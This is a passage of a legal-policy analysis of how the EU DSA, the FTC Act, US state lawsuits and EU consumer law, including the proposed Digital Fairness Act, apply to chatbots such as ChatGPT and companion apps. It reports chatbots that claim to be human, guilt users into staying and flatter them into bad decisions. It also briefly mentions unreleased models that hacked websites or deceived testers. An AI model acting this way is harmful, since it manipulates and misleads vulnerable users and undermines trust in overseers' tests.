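The Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. The words "in any format" matter because ChatGPT writes an answer where a traditional search engine lists links.

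The word "intermediary" is harder to apply to ChatGPT, because an intermediary handles other people's information and ChatGPT composes its own text. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designation six months before it happened, says that ChatGPT nonetheless provides a hosting service because it stores what users tell it and uses this to personalise results. This is plausible, but it relies on a feature that ChatGPT uses in ordinary conversation as well as in search.

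OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, about three and a half times the Digital Services Act threshold. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that this figure covers people who use the search function, so ChatGPT's whole audience is larger. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) places ChatGPT above Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, and below Google Search, with 364 million. Companies supply these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they counted.

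### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

ChatGPT already had the general duties of a search engine. The additional ones apply four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, which means from around the start of January 2027:

- **Risk assessment.** OpenAI must assess risks to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, as well as the spread of illegal content. It must then take reasonable and effective measures against them.
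- **Audit.** Independent auditors must check its compliance every year.
- **Researcher access.** Approved researchers can request data to study these risks and how well OpenAI deals with them.
- **Advertising repository.** OpenAI must publish the advertisements it shows, who placed them, how it targeted them and how many people they reached, and keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last appears.

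OpenAI has said that it is preparing to comply. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The risk assessment could have the largest effect on how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI must repeat it every year and before releasing a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. If an updated model counts as a new function, a release like the sycophantic update of April 2025 could require a written assessment of the risk to users' mental well-being. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that generative AI changes quickly through model updates and that OpenAI will have little guidance to work from.

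Giving researchers access to data could fill some gaps in the evidence on dependence, but it may be slow in practice. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six of them. Researchers without special approval can use only data that is publicly accessible on the service, and most chatbot conversations are private.

The advertising repository will show which companies paid to appear beside a conversation about debt, for example. In Europe, OpenAI initially chose advertisements by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. But a repository of labelled advertisements would not show whether a chatbot favoured a product within its answer, which was the most effective form of promotion in the e-book experiment.

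Past cases suggest that enforcement will take time. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. A case against OpenAI at the same pace would end in the second half of 2028. The Commission's July 2026 preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook show that it already treats addictive design as a matter for the DSA. Since January 2026 it has also been investigating Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which shows that a chatbot can come under the strictest rules through the platform that contains it.

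### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

ChatGPT searches the web when a user asks for today's train times, but it can answer from the model alone when he says he misses his wife. It is debatable whether the risk assessment, which clearly covers the search, also covers the conversation about his wife.

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes OpenAI's narrow description: "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". OpenAI's declared user figure also concerns search, and a conversation that consults no websites does not fit the DSA's definition of a search engine. The Commission has already divided other products this way. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature.

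Article 34(1) of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating ordinary chat as a related system, which would bring it under this duty too. The Commission's announcement supports this reading to some extent, since the Commission claims the power to investigate the functions behind a designated service and, where applicable, "any related system".

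The technical connection is close. One model can write both kinds of answer, memory can carry information from one to the other, and a single conversation may include both. The widower might ask when the pharmacy opens and then go back to talking about his wife, probably without noticing that he had used a search engine for one reply. WhatsApp's private messages and public channels are much easier to separate.

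But a connection between two systems does not make every risk from one a risk from the other. If training has made the model flatter users, the flattery can distort its search answers, so OpenAI should examine the training as part of its assessment. Dependence that develops over months of conversation without any searches comes from the chat. To include it, the Commission would have to read "related systems" as covering harm that the related system causes independently. That reading suits the DSA's aim of protecting mental well-being, but it could bring in almost any feature that a company connects to its search engine.

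Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if ordinary chat is not a related system, regulators can still examine how the model's design, from its training data to the ranking of its outputs, affects the information people receive. Regulators would learn a good deal about accuracy and political slant this way, but less about attachment. The Commission could settle the matter by telling OpenAI what the first assessment must contain, although the EU courts would make the final decision if the company objected.

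A chatbot's classification under the DSA also affects how the AI Act is enforced. When an AI system is a very large search engine, or part of one, the recitals to the July amendments make the DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining it. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but the same recitals allow officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's risk assessment showed that some users could not stop talking to ChatGPT at night, the officials enforcing Article 5 of the AI Act might have to obtain that evidence again.

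None of this would help the widower if he used a dedicated companion app. An app that offers only private conversations and doesn't search the web is neither an online platform nor a search engine under the DSA. Size is also an obstacle, since even Character.AI's worldwide audience is only about a quarter of the number that the DSA requires in the EU alone. The proposed KIDS Act would apply to such apps regardless of the DSA's threshold, but only to protect minors.

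## How far does American consumer protection law reach?

In the United States, consumer protection law applies to a companion app even if it is small, serves adults or cannot search the web. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by most businesses since 1938, and every state has a similar law. These laws work well against false claims about a chatbot, less well against chatbots that make users feel guilty, and worst against chatbots that flatter them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has so far mostly investigated chatbot providers, while at least ten states have sued them.

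### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if:

1. a company says, does or leaves out something that is likely to mislead consumers
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people choose a product or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes that the FTC also doesn't have to prove that any particular person was deceived. If a company aims a product at a specific group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

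A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act without creating a false impression. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, lost money and risks to health can be substantial injuries, but emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. A small harm to many people can qualify, though the European Commission would not count it under the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

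### A chatbot that claims to be human or to have feelings

A chatbot that tells an adult it is a real person makes a false statement that matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it, pay for it or meet it. Reuters reported in 2025 that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man from New Jersey died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real. The FTC could treat such a claim as deceptive even if a small label identified the chatbot as an AI, because fine print does not excuse a false statement.

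Context can change whether a chatbot's statement is misleading. If a user asks a companion chatbot to play a sea captain, it doesn't mislead a reasonable person by saying it was born in Nantucket.

Claims about feelings are harder to judge. Replika has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares", and a companion chatbot may tell users that it missed them. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, and no provider has good evidence that its chatbot misses users. Providers would answer that adults understand such lines as part of a character, and they would probably be right about most adults. This defence is weaker for an app aimed at young children.

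The deception test may therefore protect the most vulnerable users least. The users in Moore's chat logs believed that their chatbots were sentient, but a court might find that belief too unusual for a reasonable consumer to hold. The FTC would have a better case if the provider had aimed its advertising at people likely to believe in chatbot sentience, such as the recently bereaved.

The ban on unfair practices adds little protection unless a chatbot's claim to have feelings leads to a concrete loss. A companion chatbot that says "I missed you" does not normally harm its user's finances or health, but one that uses its supposed feelings to sell the user a more expensive subscription might.

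### A chatbot that uses guilt to keep a user talking

Suppose a widower says goodnight to his companion chatbot and it replies that it will be alone without him. The reply is false, but he may not believe it and may stay only because leaving feels unkind. The most effective tactic in De Freitas's experiment was to hint that the chatbot still had something to say. That hint need not be false, because a provider could give the chatbot something to say.

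Unfairness fits this practice better because it can cover pressure as well as lies. The FTC would probably find it easiest to show that the benefits do not outweigh the injury, since a plain goodbye would serve the widower just as well.

Whether he could reasonably avoid the injury is more debatable. The provider would point out that he can close the app. The FTC could answer that the provider cultivated the attachment that makes the app hard to close. That argument would be stronger if the user were a child.

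Injury is the hardest part to prove, for much the same reasons as under the AI Act. Guilt by itself is only an emotional harm. The FTC could add up the time lost by millions of users, but that would test the limits of the law. In 2010 a federal appeals court counted the time people spent recovering money taken through fraudulent cheques as part of their injury, but those people had also lost money.

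A companion chatbot's plea would be easier to challenge if it cost the user money. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A companion that begged a user not to cancel his subscription would raise a similar concern.

Some states have dealt with the problem of proving injury by restricting specific tactics, which makes the chatbot's reply the main evidence of a violation. Protzmann, in *AI Chatbot Companions*, explains that new laws in Connecticut and Washington restrict chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation.

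### A chatbot that flatters a user into a bad decision

Suppose a general assistant tells the woman whose manager humiliated her that she deserves better and should resign, and she then spends five months out of work. Her lost wages are a substantial injury. But the FTC would have to show that the flattery, and not her anger, led her to resign.

The provider could also argue that she could have asked a friend or told the chatbot to argue the other side. That defense works only if she knew the chatbot tended to agree with her. On benefits, the FTC would need evidence that a blunter assistant would serve users better overall. Cheng's experiments on quarrels support that claim, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, somewhat agreeable assistant improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer.

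A case against one unusually sycophantic release would be stronger than a case against agreeable assistants in general. OpenAI acknowledged that its April 2025 update encouraged impulsive actions, and the FTC could compare the update with the earlier model. But the FTC would still need evidence of the injuries the update caused, and nobody has measured them.

Deception is also hard to prove from the conversation alone, since "you deserve better" is an opinion. The FTC could more easily challenge the company's advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) mentions two earlier such cases, against DoNotPay for comparing its "robot lawyer" to a human professional and against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of its AI detector. If a provider advertised impartial advice while its own tests showed that its model usually took the user's side, the FTC could bring a similar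 case.

### The FTC's theory of hidden objectives

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception that might cover flattery even without such an advertisement. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as sources of accurate and useful answers, so users reasonably expect the systems to be designed for that purpose. A company may be deceiving users if it intentionally designs its system for a different purpose and doesn't disclose this. Errors caused by the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception.

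The FTC was mainly concerned with ideology. Its chief example was a Colorado law on discriminatory AI decisions, which it said could lead companies to alter their models' answers. (This law is separate from the state's chatbot act.) But the same reasoning could apply to a company that presents its model as a source of honest advice while training it to win approval or prolong conversations.

The outcome would depend largely on what the company chose to do. OpenAI chose to add users' thumbs-up clicks to the training of its April 2025 update, but it did not intend to make the model flatter users. According to Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, the theory targets deliberate design choices whatever the developer's motive. The FTC could argue that using the clicks was such a choice, and OpenAI could respond that the flattery was an accident. That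 defence would be much harder to make if a company kept using the clicks after its tests had revealed the flattery.

Providers could reduce their liability by disclosing the hidden aim prominently enough to change what users expect. But disclosure might protect the company better than it protects the woman who wants to resign. In the e-book experiment, more than half of readers chose a sponsored book despite warning labels. A general notice that a model learned partly from users' ratings would give the woman less information than those labels gave the readers.

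Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people should know when a system has a materially different aim from the one they expect. But according to TechFreedom, the think tank that published his comment, he objects that the FTC presumes a promise no company made and user expectations that no evidence supports. The FTC could answer the second objection by surveying users about what they think their assistants aim for. Techdirt's article argues that what the FTC calls steering is the kind of editing the First Amendment protects. It also cites the FTC's 2004 decision not to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced".

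The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July and apparently remained a proposal in December. Even a final version would only show companies how the FTC interprets section 5, and it would not bind the courts.

### What the FTC has done about companions

In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing possible harm to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, objected partly on First Amendment grounds.

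Eight months later, under Ferguson, the FTC opened a wider inquiry into companion chatbots. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm to children and inform parents of the risks. It used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing any company of breaking the law.

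The companies' answers could fill gaps in the evidence, but the public may not see the results for years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. As of December 2026, the inquiry into companion chatbots had apparently produced neither a report nor a case.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that can lead to a lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

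This investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it is not mainly about emotional dependence. The marketing documents could still matter to people who use companion chatbots, because they may show whether the companies' public assurances about safety matched what the companies knew.

### The states go to court

In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. The state's attorney general alleged that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that the suit relies on data privacy law and the state's ban on unfair and deceptive acts.

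Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Its complaint accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe even though it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. It also alleges that minors became addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion" (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The state wants damages for Floridians and an end to the practices, according to the Florida Attorney General. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* notes that Florida also claims negligence and strict liability, so the case does not depend on consumer law alone.

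On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They make two main arguments about ChatGPT's influence on users:

- **OpenAI misled the public about safety.** The states say that it led people to believe ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).
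- **The design is harmful.** Arizona alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT simulate compassion and encourage long conversations, including with minors, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) explains. It also says that ChatGPT prompted teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents.

The first argument is a conventional deception claim, which the states can support by comparing OpenAI's assurances with its internal tests. The second is closer to the harm researchers have studied, but depends more on proof that the design injured people. The suits also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue AI agents that hacked other companies. This allegation might help show that OpenAI's safety claims were false, but it has little to do with how ChatGPT influences lonely teenagers.

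*OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists mostly general consumer laws, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act. Nebraska also relies on a newer statute about the design of online services for children. The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026).

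OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm and explicit content. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's figures that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures could hide the small group of heavy, emotional users that OpenAI found in its research with MIT.

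OpenAI may have a better defence on timing. The Associated Press says that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced its version for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that this version is safer, and Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Even perfect protections would not settle claims about earlier harm or the deception of adults.

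None of these state suits appears to have led to a ruling on the merits or a settlement by December 2026. In January, Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits brought by families, but the settlements did not decide whether a companion chatbot's design can be an unfair practice.

### What the suits borrow from the Meta cases

In October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them while assuring the public that the platforms were safe. The states challenged features such as endless scrolling rather than individual posts. Arizona's case against OpenAI also combines claims about marketing and design, but the design feature it challenges is simulated compassion.

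The attorneys general coordinated their suits against OpenAI but filed them separately. Filing separately lets each state use its own consumer law and put the case to local jurors, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). It also means that OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on similar facts.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling the claims of nearly every state. The settlement shows how much pressure states can apply together, but it does not establish that an engaging design is unlawful. In 2024 a federal judge had allowed deception claims against Meta to proceed but ruled that Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people post, blocked part of the states' case on addictive features.

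Section 230 would probably be less useful to OpenAI, because ChatGPT composes its own replies. The company could argue that those replies are protected speech, a defence that plaintiffs in private suits over deaths also have to overcome.

### Quick to start, slow to finish

The main advantage of consumer protection law is that regulators can use it now. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach told reporters that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills on the subject and that most had not received a committee vote. Consumer law also protects adults, whom New York's ban on chatbot features does not cover, and it applies to what a company does, whatever the company calls its product. A provider cannot avoid section 5 of the FTC Act by describing a companion chatbot as a productivity tool or switching off its memory. But the Act does not generally apply to non-profits, so Khan Academy's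 tutor is probably outside it, although state laws may apply.

The main weakness of consumer protection law is that enforcement usually comes after the harm. Florida's complaint cites the death of Adam Raine, which happened nearly 14 months before the state sued. The case against Meta took almost three years from filing to settlement. At that pace, a suit filed in October 2026 would end in the second half of 2029, long after OpenAI had replaced the models involved. A company may also go bankrupt before a case ends, as Character.AI did. Kentucky can still seek a court order, because bankruptcy law does not pause most state enforcement, but it would have to compete with other creditors for any penalty. By the time a court orders changes to the app, it may no longer exist.

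Federal penalties are also limited. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first breach of section 5. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates that order. Many state laws allow penalties for a first breach.

Companies that want to comply have little guidance. Section 5 does not specify how affectionate a chatbot's goodbye may be or how often it should disagree with its user. Letters from regulators give some warning. In December 2025, for example, the National Association of Attorneys General demanded that developers adopt policies to counteract replies that encourage delusions. Such a letter is not law, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to argue that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. Settlement terms can also guide companies, although they bind only those that sign them.

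Washington State combines specific rules with the enforcement powers of consumer law. From January 2027, a breach of its companion chatbot law will count as an unfair or deceptive act, so providers can read the rules in advance and the attorney general doesn't have to prove separately that the conduct was unfair. But the rule against guilt tactics protects only minors. If a companion chatbot pleaded with a widower in Seattle to stay in the conversation, the state would still have to bring a case under general consumer protection law.

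## How far does European consumer protection law reach?

A widower in Lisbon would have one advantage over a widower in Seattle, because European consumer authorities do not have to prove that he lost money or fell ill before they act against a companion chatbot that pressures him. They do have to show that the pressure was likely to change a decision about a product, such as whether to renew his subscription. This requirement is the law's main limit, because a chatbot that changes his vote or his opinion of his sister has usually not affected a decision about a product.

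The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its national law. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a single regulation that applies directly across the EU. It would keep the directive's main rules and add others on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it.

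### From the blacklist to the general clause

The directive covers any company that targets consumers in the EU, including one in California, and applies before, during and after a sale. Authorities usually start with its most specific rules, which need the least proof:

1. The blacklist names practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product cures an illness. An authority has to prove only that the company did what the list forbids.
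2. A practice that is not on the list may still be misleading or aggressive. It is misleading if it deceives people or leaves out something they need to know. It is aggressive if it significantly impairs their freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means using a position of power over someone to apply pressure.
3. The general clause covers everything else. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, the care that people can expect of an honest trader, and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

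A practice that is not on the blacklist is banned only if it is likely to make someone take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision concerns whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a contractual right. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this broadly, so that even entering a shop counts. The Commission's 2021 guidance also counts continuing to use an online service. Article 3(3) of the Digital Fairness Act would write that reading into law, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

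Courts normally ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. If a company could foresee that its practice would mainly affect a group made vulnerable by infirmity, age or credulity, courts ask how it would affect the average member of that group instead. The Commission treats those three characteristics as examples, so grief or loneliness might also count.

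### When is a conversation a commercial practice?

The directive applies to what a trader does in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The trader is the chatbot's provider, and services count as products even when users give data or attention instead of money. An authority can order a provider to stop an unfair practice without proving intent or negligence, whether the provider wrote a manipulative line or the model learned it in training.

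| What the chatbot does | Decision it affects | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Begs a user to renew his subscription | Whether to keep paying | Yes |
| Recommends a hotel that paid for the mention | Whether to book | Yes, but who is liable may be disputed |
| Pleads with a user who has said goodbye | Whether to keep using the service | Probably |
| Tells a user to resign from her job | Whether to stay with an employer | Probably not |
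| Argues for a political candidate | How to vote | No |

The renewal plea is the clearest case. Suppose the widower's subscription is about to end and his companion says that it will disappear for ever unless he pays. If the company would keep his account, the statement is misleading. It may also be aggressive, because the directive requires courts to consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement, and the widower has told the app that his wife died. The blacklist includes a similar ban, on telling consumers that a trader's job or livelihood depends on a sale, but it doesn't quite cover the plea because a fictional companion has neither.

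A chatbot's plea to stay for another half-hour involves no payment, so the case depends on treating continued use as a transactional decision. De Freitas's experiment on goodbyes measured this decision. An authority would not have to show that the extra time harmed anyone, which the AI Act would require. It would still struggle to argue that a delay of 26 seconds is a significant loss of free choice. The general clause on professional diligence may fit better, since the wellness app Flourish shows that a provider can avoid such pleas.

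The woman whose chatbot encouraged her to resign may have lost five months' pay, but resigning was not a decision about a product someone was selling her. An authority could argue less directly that flattery may distort the decision to keep using the chatbot, because Cheng's participants were more inclined to return to a sycophantic one. If that argument succeeded, the provider might have to reduce the flattery, but the case would not be about her resignation. An advertisement that falsely promised impartial advice would be easier to challenge, as in the United States.

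The directive does not cover a political argument with no advertiser behind it, however misleading the argument is. This limit makes sense because newspapers also sell opinions, and if every opinion in a paid product were a commercial practice, consumer authorities would have to supervise editorials. A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025, but it is aimed at campaigns and the services they pay for. A provider that slanted its chatbot's answers because of its own convictions would probably fall outside both laws.

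Consumer protection law can cover a chatbot's false statements about its provider's own service. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a cable company had engaged in a commercial practice by giving a single customer the wrong date for the end of his contract. A provider may therefore be in breach if its chatbot wrongly tells one user that he can't cancel until March, but probably not if the chatbot tells him something false about immigration.

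### Advertising inside a chatbot

OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT in Europe in 2026. It labels the advertisements and keeps them separate from the chatbot's answers, which is broadly what European law requires. Hiding commercial intent is a misleading omission unless the intent is obvious from the context. The law's blacklist of unfair practices also bans paid articles that look like independent journalism, and search results that hide that a company paid for its place.

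The ban on hidden paid results fits a chatbot that searches for hotels and puts a sponsoring hotel first. It fits less well when the model recommends that hotel from memory during a conversation about a holiday, because the user may not have searched for anything. The rule on misleading omissions would still apply to the hotel, because the chatbot is promoting its product.

A provider that writes the chatbot's instructions, generates the recommendation and takes the hotel's money would have a weak case for avoiding liability by comparing itself to a publisher. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the directive could not be used against a German newspaper that printed sponsored articles without the label that national law required, because the articles promoted other companies' products. National laws may also require a label, as Germany's did.

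The e-book experiment showed that much of the influence remains even with a proper label, so a provider could comply with every disclosure rule and still sell its influence over users.

The Digital Fairness Act would tighten some of these rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that influencers would have to mark each promotional message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". A companion that recommends a face cream to someone who trusts it plays much the same role as an influencer. But the proposal defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience, whereas a companion persona is not a trader and talks to one person at a time.

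The proposal would also ban advertisements that rely on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, sexuality or political opinions. The Digital Services Act already bans this on online platforms, which do not include search engines. The new ban would probably apply if ChatGPT remembered that a user had depression and chose advertisements accordingly. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an advertisement chosen only from the topic of the current conversation. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal's article on advertising does not include one.

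### What Article 10 would change

Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, so it leaves out a companion app that offers only private chats.

It would be strange to exclude a chatbot's words from its interface, since people operate the product by talking to it, but a provider could argue that the interface consists of buttons, menus and settings and that the words are content. The companion's reply to a goodbye serves the same purpose as a cancellation screen that asks "Are you sure?" A court could also treat the system prompt as part of the design. If so, a breach of Article 10 would automatically count as unfair, and the authority would not have to prove separately that the provider lacked diligence.

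Article 10 still wouldn't cover influence on beliefs alone. According to the Commission's explanation of the proposal, the new rules would apply only to conduct that qualifies as a commercial practice, so an interface that manipulated people into supporting a political party would fall outside them if it affected no decision about a product.

A longer blacklist would deal with the most obvious tricks. It would have 62 entries, ten of them on manipulative design, according to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten as they stood in a leaked draft. Four could matter to people who use companion chatbots:

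- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- repeatedly pressing people to change a decision they have made
- sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user.

A companion that asked the widower three times to reconsider cancelling would probably break the rule on repeated pressure, but a single "please stay" might not. The ban on false notifications is harder to apply. If the app sends him a message saying "Anna misses you", and Anna is a character the company invented, the provider can argue that the notification is true because Anna did write to him. An authority would reply that the message is false because nobody misses him.

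The Commission could add further designs to this part of the blacklist without a new law. It might, for example, ban false hints that a companion chatbot has something more to say. A provider could get around that ban by making the hints true, though the proposal also forbids conduct that undermines compliance with its chapter on digital fairness.

### Who would count as vulnerable?

The proposal would replace the directive's "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" with disability, age, credulity, or a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Bereavement would easily qualify, but a man who is lonely because he has moved to a new city may not, even if he talks to a companion chatbot every night.

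Sibony and colleagues welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She points out that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect and adapt to such moments.

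Her objection is especially strong for companion chatbots, because users' messages to them reveal when the users are most vulnerable. A threshold of gravity made more sense for a salesman who happened to call on a grieving family than it does for software that could time an offer to the worst hour of an ordinary bad week. Lawmakers could keep the threshold for general advertising and drop it where a company sells to people by using what they have confided.

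### An off switch for simulated affection

The proposal covers companion chatbots mainly through Article 17, on addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal describes the article as covering autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and "certain AI interactions" that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Reports on the leaked draft were more specific. Punto Informatico mentioned provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships, and *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, described a right to switch off AI features that simulate a relationship to encourage people to keep interacting.

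On that description, the rule depends on how a product behaves, not on whether its provider calls it a companion, so it would apply to a general assistant that told users it had missed them. For adults, it would mainly require the provider to let them turn this behaviour off, rather than prohibit it.

This could work well for a general assistant. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals and finds its affection tiresome could switch to a plainer version and lose nothing. But on a dedicated companion app, people are paying for the simulated relationship, and the app might have little to offer without it. The people most likely to need the switch may also be the least likely to use it, like the participants in Kirk's trial who came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

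The Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, although 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. She also fears that companies will use the option to turn these features off as a defence. The proposal should state that if a companion's pleas amount to manipulation under Article 10, a setting that lets the widower turn them off does not make them lawful.

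### Assistants that buy things

Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš explains that a company offering such an agent would have to ask the user, at first use, to choose one of three settings: approve every contract, approve only certain kinds, or let the agent act alone. The user could change the choice at any time. A duty to give information is meant to stop the software from becoming a "double agent" that serves a seller while appearing to serve the buyer.

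These rules would cover a general assistant that books a hotel, even if the user approves each booking, but would not normally cover one that only persuades the user to make the booking. The sales talk in the e-book experiment would therefore fall under the ordinary rules on hidden advertising.

### Who would enforce it

National authorities currently enforce the directive, and they differ in their resources and in how they interpret it. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission itself investigate some infringements that affect much of the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep a lower scale of fines, in which the maximum for coordinated cross-border cases must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

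The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Even if Parliament and the member states agreed in 2027, which would be fast, companies would not have to comply until 2028.

### The objections, and what researchers asked for

Industry groups opposed the Digital Fairness Act before it existed. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) argued that consumer, data protection and digital laws already cover manipulative design and addictive features, and that the EU should enforce them instead of adding another. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made the same case. They are partly right, since an authority could probably already act against a companion chatbot that pleads with users to renew. But Domínguez de Olazábal answers that existing law often failed to stop the deceptive designs it prohibited, because authorities had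 to prove each case from general principles. A blacklist of specific practices would spare authorities most of that work.

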